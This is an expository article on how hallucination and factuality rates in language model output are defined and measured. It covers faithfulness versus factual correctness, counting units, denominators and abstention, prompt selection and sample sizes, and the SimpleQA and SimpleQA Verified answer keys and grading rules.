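# Measuring factuality and hallucination rates in generated text

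## What a hallucination rate measures

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and a hallucination rate is how often a model produces one. Developers such as OpenAI publish these rates in the documents they release with new models.

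The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support. Large language models often answer without a source document, and for their output the term came to include factual errors as well. All these meanings are still in use. Some researchers also require that the model sound confident, though only 35% of the papers audited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) define hallucination as a confident error.

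Nearly every study uses a few common terms. A short-form answer is a word or a phrase, such as the name of a prizewinner. A long-form answer runs to a paragraph or more and contains many claims. A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge on its own. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and adds that his novels explore alienation. The first claim is false, because Jon Fosse won, and the second is true. Each claim or answer needs a verdict, such as supported, contradicted or not decidable. A language model instructed to give verdicts is called a judge. Verdicts by people are called human labels, and researchers compare automatic methods against them. Human labels differ from users' impressions. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, had 193 people rate how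 reliable chatbot answers seemed to them, without establishing whether the answers were true.

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of things checked. Its value depends on four choices: what counts as an error, what unit is counted, what goes in the denominator, and how noncommittal answers are treated.

### The standard

Suppose a prompt contains a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct.

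A statement is factually correct if it agrees with the world, and faithful if a supplied source supports it, whether or not the source is right. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses an example in which the source wrongly gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A summary that repeats 2001 is faithful but false, while one that gives the real year, 1998, is true but unfaithful. Adding that Google has its headquarters in California would also make a summary unfaithful, because that statement is true but doesn't appear in the source.

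A generated text can be unfaithful to its source in two ways. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error adds something that isn't in it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with an article on the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error, and one that adds Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic error. A checker can establish an intrinsic error from the article alone. For an extrinsic error, the article shows only that the statement is missing, so the checker needs outside evidence to find out whether it is true.

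Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how much the standard matters. They took 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by different automatic systems and one by BBC journalists. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked every span that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word of it. By that rule, between 73.1% and 79.3% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries, and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%.

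The BBC journalists' summaries did no better, and 76.9% of them contained information that was not in the article. Journalists write these sentences as introductions and include background that the rest of the article leaves out. That background can be true without appearing in the article, so a faithfulness rate cannot stand in for a rate of falsehood.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Some added information was correct, such as the year of a London mayoral election, 2016, which the article never mentioned. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article, and 34.7% were acceptable if true additions were allowed. Its error rate on the same texts is therefore 73.1% or 65.3%, depending on whether true additions count as errors.

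Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues noted the lack of consensus and thought such additions acceptable when they improve the summary. That seems right for a news digest but wrong for a summary of a contract or a patient's file, where the reader wants to know what is in the document. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) avoids the dispute by giving true additions a separate label, which is probably the safest choice for anyone who does not know how readers will use the figures.

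A further standard, from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), causes some confusion because it reserves the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo instead of Paris. Bang and colleagues class this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer fits the training data. They also use "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, whereas Maynez and colleagues used it for additions to a document. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, object that a model may have learned from other sources, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article is weak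 evidence that an answer conflicts with the training data.

### The unit

Suppose a conversation has four answers, and only the fourth contains an error. That answer makes ten claims in five sentences, and one claim is false. The error rate within that answer is 10% by claim and 20% by sentence. Across the conversation, the rate is 25% by answer and 100% by conversation.

Measuring hallucination rates over larger units, such as whole answers, penalises length. If each claim has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten claims and a p of 5%, that is about 40%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula overstates the effect, but longer answers are still more likely to contain an error.

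Counting errors by claim or by response can reverse a ranking. For the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI reported both the share of claims in real ChatGPT traffic that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. The rates for o3 were 12.7% by claim and 22.0% by response, while those for GPT-4o were 12.9% and 20.6%. So o3 did slightly better by claim and slightly worse by response, though both gaps are too small to give either ordering much weight. The two rates were close for gpt-5-thinking, at 4.5% by claim and 4.8% by response.

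A single benchmark may use more than one unit of measurement. Fan and colleagues test models in multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. They count individual claims in the first three subjects but judge each programming answer as a whole, because programming answers seldom include citations that a checker could follow.

### The denominator and abstention

Abstention means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. Take a test of 1,000 short questions (N) on which a model gives 400 correct answers (C) and 300 wrong ones (W), and abstains on the remaining 300. The same 300 errors yield different rates:

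| Errors as a share of | Formula | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | W / N | 30% |
| questions the model answered | W / (C + W) | 43% |
| questions the model did not get right | W / (N − C) | 50% |

All of these are in current use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls W / N the hallucination rate and also reports W / (C + W). Multiplying the second figure by the share of questions answered gives W / N (43% of 70% is 30%). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert questions, divides by only the wrong, partially correct and abstained answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, also divides by incorrect responses alone, counting refusals as incorrect.

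Leaving correct answers out of the denominator makes the rate a measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know. This is useful but easy to misread. A model with 950 right answers, 50 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100% on this formula and 5% on W / N. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Yet when the two models did answer, they were wrong about equally often. Leaving aside partially correct answers, W / (C + W) was about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku.

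Definitions in words often don't specify the denominator. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains its hallucination rate with the question "did the model answer the question incorrectly", which fits W / N and W / (C + W) equally well.

When abstentions count in the denominator, a model can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about particular entities, the responses of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched the entity's description equally often, 38.80% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. The remaining responses were abstentions, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma. Larger models also differ in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of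 the time and o4-mini 1%.

Evaluators' instructions and scoring rules also affect these numbers. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, and without that instruction the same models would probably guess more. Evaluators must also decide how to score a hedged reply, such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1998". If the answer is wrong, Kim and colleagues class it as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. Jackson and colleagues count it as an error, because they accept only replies that give no answer as abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* recognises refusals by a list of key phrases, so its verdict may depend on how the model words its reply.

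### How the methods developed

Researchers first evaluated machine summaries by word overlap. ROUGE, a measure from 2003, counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with one written by a person. It is easy to compute, but a false summary can score well. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already won the election scored higher on single-word overlap than two of the four other summaries. Across all the summaries, this form of ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.197 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness.

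Human readers exposed the problem, but using three per summary cost too much to repeat for every new system, so researchers automated the comparison with the source. Entailment metrics, which estimate whether the document implies the summary, reached a correlation of 0.431 with human judgments in the same study. Question-answering metrics, such as *FEQA* (2020), turn a summary into questions and check whether the document gives the same answers. The version that Maynez and colleagues tried reached only 0.044, which they attributed to errors accumulating across steps.

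These metrics need a source document, but chatbots often answer without one. Their answers are also often long and mix true and false statements, so a single verdict is not enough. Starting in 2023, researchers used methods such as FActScore to split long answers into claims and check each one against a body of reference text. No fixed body of text covers every topic, so later judges search the web instead. The widely used SAFE uses only the snippets on Google's results pages, which may omit the passage needed to check a claim. The judge that Fan and colleagues built opens the full pages and PDFs. Its judgments of whether a source supported a claim's content matched human labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The test covered just over 120 claims, so the difference is about seven claims.

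### The order of work

After settling the four choices, an evaluator decides what to ask and how many questions to use. The evaluator then checks short answers against an answer key and summaries against their source. Long answers have to be split into claims, which a language model usually checks against retrieved evidence. Where there is no key, source or search to rely on, the evaluator has to look for signs of error in the model's own output. The evaluator compares these verdicts with human labels to see how far to trust them before computing a score. The last step is to compare the score with published rates and decide what conclusions it can support. Law, medicine, languages other than English and image descriptions all require changes to this procedure.

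## Choosing the prompts and the sample size

A model's hallucination rate can vary widely with the prompts used to measure it. An evaluator has to decide which kinds of prompts the rate should represent and how many to use.

### Sources of prompts

An evaluator can estimate how often users encounter errors by sampling prompts from real conversations, as OpenAI did for its ChatGPT figures. The resulting rate applies to one product's users over one period. Companies rarely share their logs, though, and real prompts have no answer key. Many are requests for things like poems or emails, which contain few facts to check.

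WildHallucinations, a 2024 benchmark, took the names of people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations, and asked models to write about each one. About half of the names had no Wikipedia page, and models made more errors on those. The benchmark covers subjects that interest users but doesn't include the questions they asked, so it can't estimate the error rate in the original conversations.

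Evaluators can also write questions that resemble the ones people ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The charity prepared benchmark answers for comparison with the chatbots' answers. But nobody knows what share of real queries each question represents, so the error rate on such a set is only a rough guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

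Some benchmarks keep only questions that models got wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes the low initial scores, such as 2.7% accuracy for GPT-4o, to this filtering. OpenAI also favoured hard questions for SimpleQA.

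Sets made up of questions that models got wrong leave room to measure progress, but their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 questions wrong and an evaluator keeps only those 500. The model's error rate on the new set starts at 100%, though the model hasn't changed. On a second run the rate will probably fall, because some of the errors were due to chance. Models that weren't used to select the questions have an advantage over those that were, so ranking the two groups together is unfair.

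A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" (Norway never joined). Other prompts ask about an invented person, medicine or company. Checking the answers takes little work, because the evaluator knows in advance that any detailed description is wrong. These prompts estimate how often a model accepts a mistake or makes up details. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, the evaluator would also need to know how often users make such mistakes. The evaluator should also include real but obscure names, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing every question.

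### How much the prompts affect the rate

Questions about rare subjects show how errors increase when training data is scarce. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The papers came from eight disciplines and 13 citation ranges, with up to 100 papers for each combination. Developers don't disclose their training data, so they used citation counts to approximate how often a paper appears in it. Highly cited papers did tend to appear more often in two open training corpora.

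For each paper, the researchers counted the names that matched (M), the names that the model invented (H) and the real authors it left out (U). Their main error rate was

(H + U) / (M + H + U)

If a paper has five authors and the model names three of them plus two other people, the rate is 4/7, or 57%, because four of the seven distinct names are either missing or wrong. On papers with at most two citations, the rate averaged above 98% for all three models. On papers with more than 4,096 citations, it averaged about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate also counts omitted authors, which are not hallucinations, but the share of names that the models invented followed the same trend, falling from 98% to 24% on average across the three models.

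The mix of papers has a large effect on the overall rate. Zhong and colleagues sampled similar numbers of papers from most citation ranges, but 37% of the papers in their full collection have two citations or fewer, and only about one in 10,000 has more than 4,096. The average share of invented names is about 79% if every range counts equally, and about 95% if each range is weighted by its number of papers. Users presumably ask more often about famous papers, so a rate weighted by their questions could be far below both.

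The form of the question also affects the results. The prompt asked for a list of names and gave the models no option to abstain, which probably made them invent more names. When GPT-4o had to pick the right author list out of four, it scored 79% on the least-cited papers after a correction for guessing. Without the four options, it could name almost none of those authors.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how much prompts and models influence scores. They had 79 models answer the same 80 prompts once each, and scored every answer for imagination and for hallucination by fixed rules. For the 58 models with complete scores, they used a generalizability analysis to split the variance in scores into differences between prompts, differences between models, and a remainder. The remainder combines chance with the tendency of particular models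 to do well on particular prompts. Prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores, and models for 0.41%.

Those percentages do not describe hallucination. The equivalent split for the hallucination scores follows from two reliability figures that Tang and colleagues report. If Vₘ, Vₚ and Vᵣ are the variances due to models, prompts and the remainder, and n is the number of prompts, then

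G = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vᵣ/n)

Φ = Vₘ / (Vₘ + (Vₚ + Vᵣ)/n)

G is the reliability of a comparison between models on the same prompts. Φ is lower because it also accounts for chance in which prompts the evaluator picked. With 80 prompts, G was 0.765 and Φ was 0.663 for hallucination, which implies that prompts accounted for about 39% of the variance and models for about 2.4%. At those proportions, it would take about 220 prompts to raise G to 0.9 and about 370 to raise Φ to 0.9.

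The exact shares probably do not carry over to ordinary factual questions, because the tasks were varied and mostly creative, such as finding unusual uses for an object or writing a story from a fact sheet, and "hallucination" meant content that the prompt did not support. But the authorship results show a similar pattern. Each model's error rate differed by more than 60 percentage points between the least-cited and most-cited papers, while the models' error rates on the most-cited papers were within 20 points of each other.

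A hallucination rate averaged over different kinds of task depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so a benchmark should also report the rate for each kind. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark, checks claims in nine domains, so its overall rate depends on how much weight each domain gets.

### How many answers

If n answers are independent and a share p of them contain an error, the 95% interval for the true rate is approximately

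p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Answers | Interval around a 5% rate | Upper limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 4.3 points | 3% |
| 400 | ± 2.1 points | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.4 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.4 points | 0.03% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers. The formula is unreliable when there are few errors, and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is safer. For 20 errors in 400 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%.

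When a sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 answers without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Distinguishing two models takes many more answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs to give about

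n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. For rates of 5% and 4%, that is about 6,700 per model.

This assumes that the two models answer different questions. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed. Suppose both models get the same 3% of questions wrong, model A alone gets another 2% wrong, and model B alone gets another 1% wrong. Their rates are still 5% and 4%, but about 2,350 shared questions are enough, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Tang and colleagues compared 1,653 pairs of models on their imagination scores. They could distinguish 54 pairs when they matched the scores prompt by prompt, and none when they ignored the matching.

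Errors also cluster within long answers, as when a model confuses two people with the same name. If each answer contains m claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is ρ, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 400 answers with 8,000 claims give about as much information as 2,760 independent claims. At a 5% error rate, the interval is ± 0.8 percentage points instead of ± 0.5. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole answers with all their claims.

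### Repeated runs

Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Repeated runs show how often this happens, but they add little precision to the estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose an evaluator asks 400 questions ten times each, the error rate is 5%, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8. The extra runs narrow the 95% confidence interval only from ± 2.1 points to ± 1.9. Asking 4,000 different questions once would narrow it to ± 0.7.

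Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. That gives about 70 answers per question from each chatbot, which is plenty to show whether its answers change, but 22 questions is a small sample for drawing conclusions about factual questions in general. The charity scored consistency separately from factuality, which makes sense because a chatbot can repeat the same error every day. It found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, and some chatbots presented outdated information as current.

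A high average can also hide occasional failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts in families of four related variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the prompts are not questions of fact (one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them), but the same scoring would work for factual questions.

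Even the single-attempt figures are probably higher than the error rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong. If Google adds them, scores from before and after will not be directly comparable.

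Rewording a question usually reveals more variation in correctness than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on questions from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and five runs per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often across wordings than across repeat runs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time across repeat runs. An evaluator who can collect several answers per question should therefore vary the wording.

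### Settings to fix and report

Access to web search can greatly change the results of a factuality test. The models in the authorship study had no search, and Zhong and colleagues warn against applying the error rates to assistants that can look up a paper. Evaluators often query a model through its programming interface, where search may be off even if the consumer app uses it.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, also affects the rate, for example by encouraging or discouraging abstention. Reasoning effort controls how much working a model does before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that increasing it improved results on text and symbolic tasks far more than on visual ones. Tang and colleagues turned reasoning modes off, so their scores may not match those of the same models in normal use.

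Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Tang and colleagues ranked 43 models by hallucination at temperatures of 0.85 and 0. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.877, so some models changed places. Results can vary even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable word. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated runs at this setting differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

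Several of these choices can affect the results at once. *Measured or Real?* (2026) used 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples on a multiple-choice science test. Estimates of each question's difficulty had a reliability of at most 0.65 when they came from a single combination. Averaging all 32 gave a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that beat guessing. An evaluator who can run only one combination should publish the exact prompt, settings, model version and test dates, since developers often update their models.

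## Short questions with a fixed answer key

Wrong answers to short questions are the easiest factual errors to count. The evaluator writes the questions, records an accepted answer to each (the reference answer), and compares the model's replies with these answers, which together form the answer key. Marking takes no research once the key exists, so most of the effort goes into writing questions with exactly one right answer and making sure the key is correct.

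SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. The test has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

### Writing and confirming the questions

Human annotators wrote SimpleQA's questions, and each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. Annotators couldn't just ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. They had to ask for the city or the company. A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, since a later season could change the answer. Annotators also supplied a link to a page that supported the answer, and every question had to be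 answerable as of 31 December 2023.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and judged whether the question had one indisputable answer that would not change. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second annotator had doubts. They also required supporting pages from at least two different websites. Agreement between two people is weak evidence if both read the same page. The website rule reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because websites copy from each other, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

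The annotators also selected questions for difficulty. They saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Early scores were therefore low. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and abstained on 1.0%. The questions were also hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used to select them. It got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong.

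Selecting questions that models get wrong also tends to select questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and the evaluator tries them all on a model that answers 10% of questions incorrectly. The evaluator marks the model wrong on about 990 questions with a correct reference answer and on the 100 with a wrong one. Keeping only those questions raises the share of wrong reference answers from 1% to about 9%. An independent check after the selection, like the one for SimpleQA, removes many of these errors.

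To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions. In 28 cases, the annotator's answer differed from the key because the question or the key was faulty, and the researchers put the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.

### Grading the replies

The evaluator asks the model each question without answer options and keeps the whole reply, because a hedge or an added detail can change the grade. SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

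Exact text matching would mark many right answers wrong, such as "sasha and malia obama" where the key has "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". Wei and colleagues instead had a language model grade each reply, given the question, the reference answer, and written rules and examples. They checked 300 of the grades themselves, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with two.

Google researchers published a revised version of the test with new grading rules in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). To find replies that the old rules handled badly, they had the grader mark each reply ten times at a high temperature. They then read the replies whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information didn't exist, and soft refusals. Any evaluator can use this method to find gaps in a set of grading rules.

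Both grading prompts use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is Malia and Sasha:

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, with their dates of birth | correct | correct |
| Probably Malia and Sasha, but not sure | correct | correct |
| Malia | incorrect | incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | incorrect | incorrect |
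| Perhaps a child named James, but check this | incorrect | incorrect |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | incorrect | not attempted |
| Two children, one of them Malia, the other unknown | not attempted | not attempted |

Hedging doesn't affect the grade if the reply settles on one answer. The two tests differ in how they grade a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one. Neither marks such a reply correct, so a model can't get credit by listing guesses. But only the older test counts it as incorrect, so the same replies produce a lower error rate on the newer test.

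The revised rules also grade denying a fact differently from failing to find it. "Barack Obama does not have any children" is graded as incorrect, while a reply that no information about his children could be found is graded as not attempted.

For numeric answers, SimpleQA originally required a match to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is "120k", then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is not. The rule is very strict when the reference answer is exact. The key gives 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader failed a reply of 2,111,532, which is off by about 0.002%. The original grading prompt also breaks this rule by mistake in an example about leaving out the unit, where it accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

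Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an acceptable range, stored next to each numeric answer. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, numbers from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. The new rule can be stricter than the old one. The revised prompt gives "120k" a range of 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k are now wrong. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted under both rules, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer.

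A short-form test can miss a hallucination in the same sentence as a right answer. The revised SimpleQA prompt instructs the grader to judge only the direct answer and ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the answer key. One question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he served until May 1950. Under this rule, the reply is correct whether or not the added date is true.

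An evaluator can catch those errors by grading each reply twice. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) did this for FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that test current knowledge. Their relaxed grade covers only the main answer, while their strict grade requires every fact in the reply to be accurate and up to date. Two of the researchers graded 100 answers separately and agreed on 99% of the relaxed grades and 96% of the strict ones. The highest overall accuracy of any model was 46.4% under relaxed grading and 32.0% under strict.

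Vu and colleagues suggest using the gap between the two grades to measure hallucination. That only works if nothing else contributes to the gap. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, much of the gap came from outdated answers and refusals. Strict grading also takes more work, because the grader has to check facts that aren't in the key, and an automatic judge may penalise extra detail that is true.

### SimpleQA Verified and its scores

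Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the questions they removed had nothing wrong with their answers:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Allow no two questions to share a source page | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
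| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. A model unusually good or bad at those dates would have had a misleading score. Haas and colleagues also corrected some reference answers, replaced broken or irrelevant links, and fixed cases where the reference answer gave a full date but the question asked only for a month and year, or the reverse.

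The conflict check removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far more than the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. But the standards differ, because Haas and colleagues removed numeric questions whose sources were more than 5% away from the key, even if the key might have been right. They had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which would have raised the share of faulty ones.

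Cleaning made the test easier. The F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0% to 56.5% after the conflicting questions were removed, and to 58.4% once the numeric ranges were added. Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6%.

Haas and colleagues tested 13 models without web search. Four of them illustrate the range of results, with the share of incorrect answers calculated from the published figures:

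| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4 had by far the fewest correct answers of the four and also the fewest wrong ones. The main argument for using three grades is that a single accuracy figure would not show how few answers were wrong. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, also deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

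Scores have risen since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro in December, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Infostart's *Magabiztos tévedések* (2026), a Hungarian news report from April, reports that new models score 60% to 80% in Google's tests without search. According to Haas and colleagues, models with search get nearly everything right, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model knows unaided.

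Scores from different organisations may not be comparable even on the same 1,000 questions. On 27 August 2026, the research institute Epoch AI began telling models with every question that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% with the instruction.

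The new instruction makes accuracy a fairer comparison of what models know, because cautious models no longer lose points for abstaining. But the share of wrong answers under this instruction is a poor measure of how often those models hallucinate when they are free to decline. Epoch AI retired its older scores, and an evaluator should not put older and newer scores in the same table.

### How answer keys fail

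Some facts change after the evaluator writes the key. For example, FreshQA includes a question about the most recent winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, and the answer changes every year. Grading with an old key marks up-to-date answers wrong and outdated ones right, which can favour older models over newer ones.

Vu and colleagues handle answers that change over time by giving each FreshQA question a date for its next review. They leave out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week. They sort the rest by whether the answer almost never changes, changes over several years, or changes within about a year, with a fourth group for questions with false premises. A question can move between groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when they wrote it, but would become an ordinary question if he married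 again. Researchers have to use the latest version of the key and test soon after its release. To compare models, they should run them all at about the same time against the same version, as Vu and colleagues did on 26 April 2023.

Another remedy is to put the date in the question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a question set limited to facts that don't change or that the question ties to a time, such as who was US president in 1995. Such a key needs little maintenance, but it can't be used to test whether a model's knowledge is current. Outdated knowledge was a serious weakness of the models that Vu and colleagues tested. Without search, GPT-4 never got more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right, and it refused to answer 60% of them.

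Ambiguous questions are a common problem. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. One asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November. Another asks how many career sacks the American football player Clay Matthews has, but a father and son share that name, with 69.5 and 91.5 sacks respectively.

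In a sample of 100 questions, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39%), followed by an unclear property (27%), such as whether an episode count includes a special. Many of the ambiguities only become apparent after some research, so an evaluator can't find them by rereading the questions.

If the key has only one answer to an ambiguous question, a true reply can count as a hallucination. In the development set of Min and colleagues, 49% of the questions had one answer, 23% had two, 14% had three and 13% had four or more. If the key listed one valid answer picked at random and a model did the same, the model would be marked wrong on about 30% of the questions without making a false statement. The real effect is smaller, because people and models tend to favour the same reading, but it could still exceed the true error rate of a good model.

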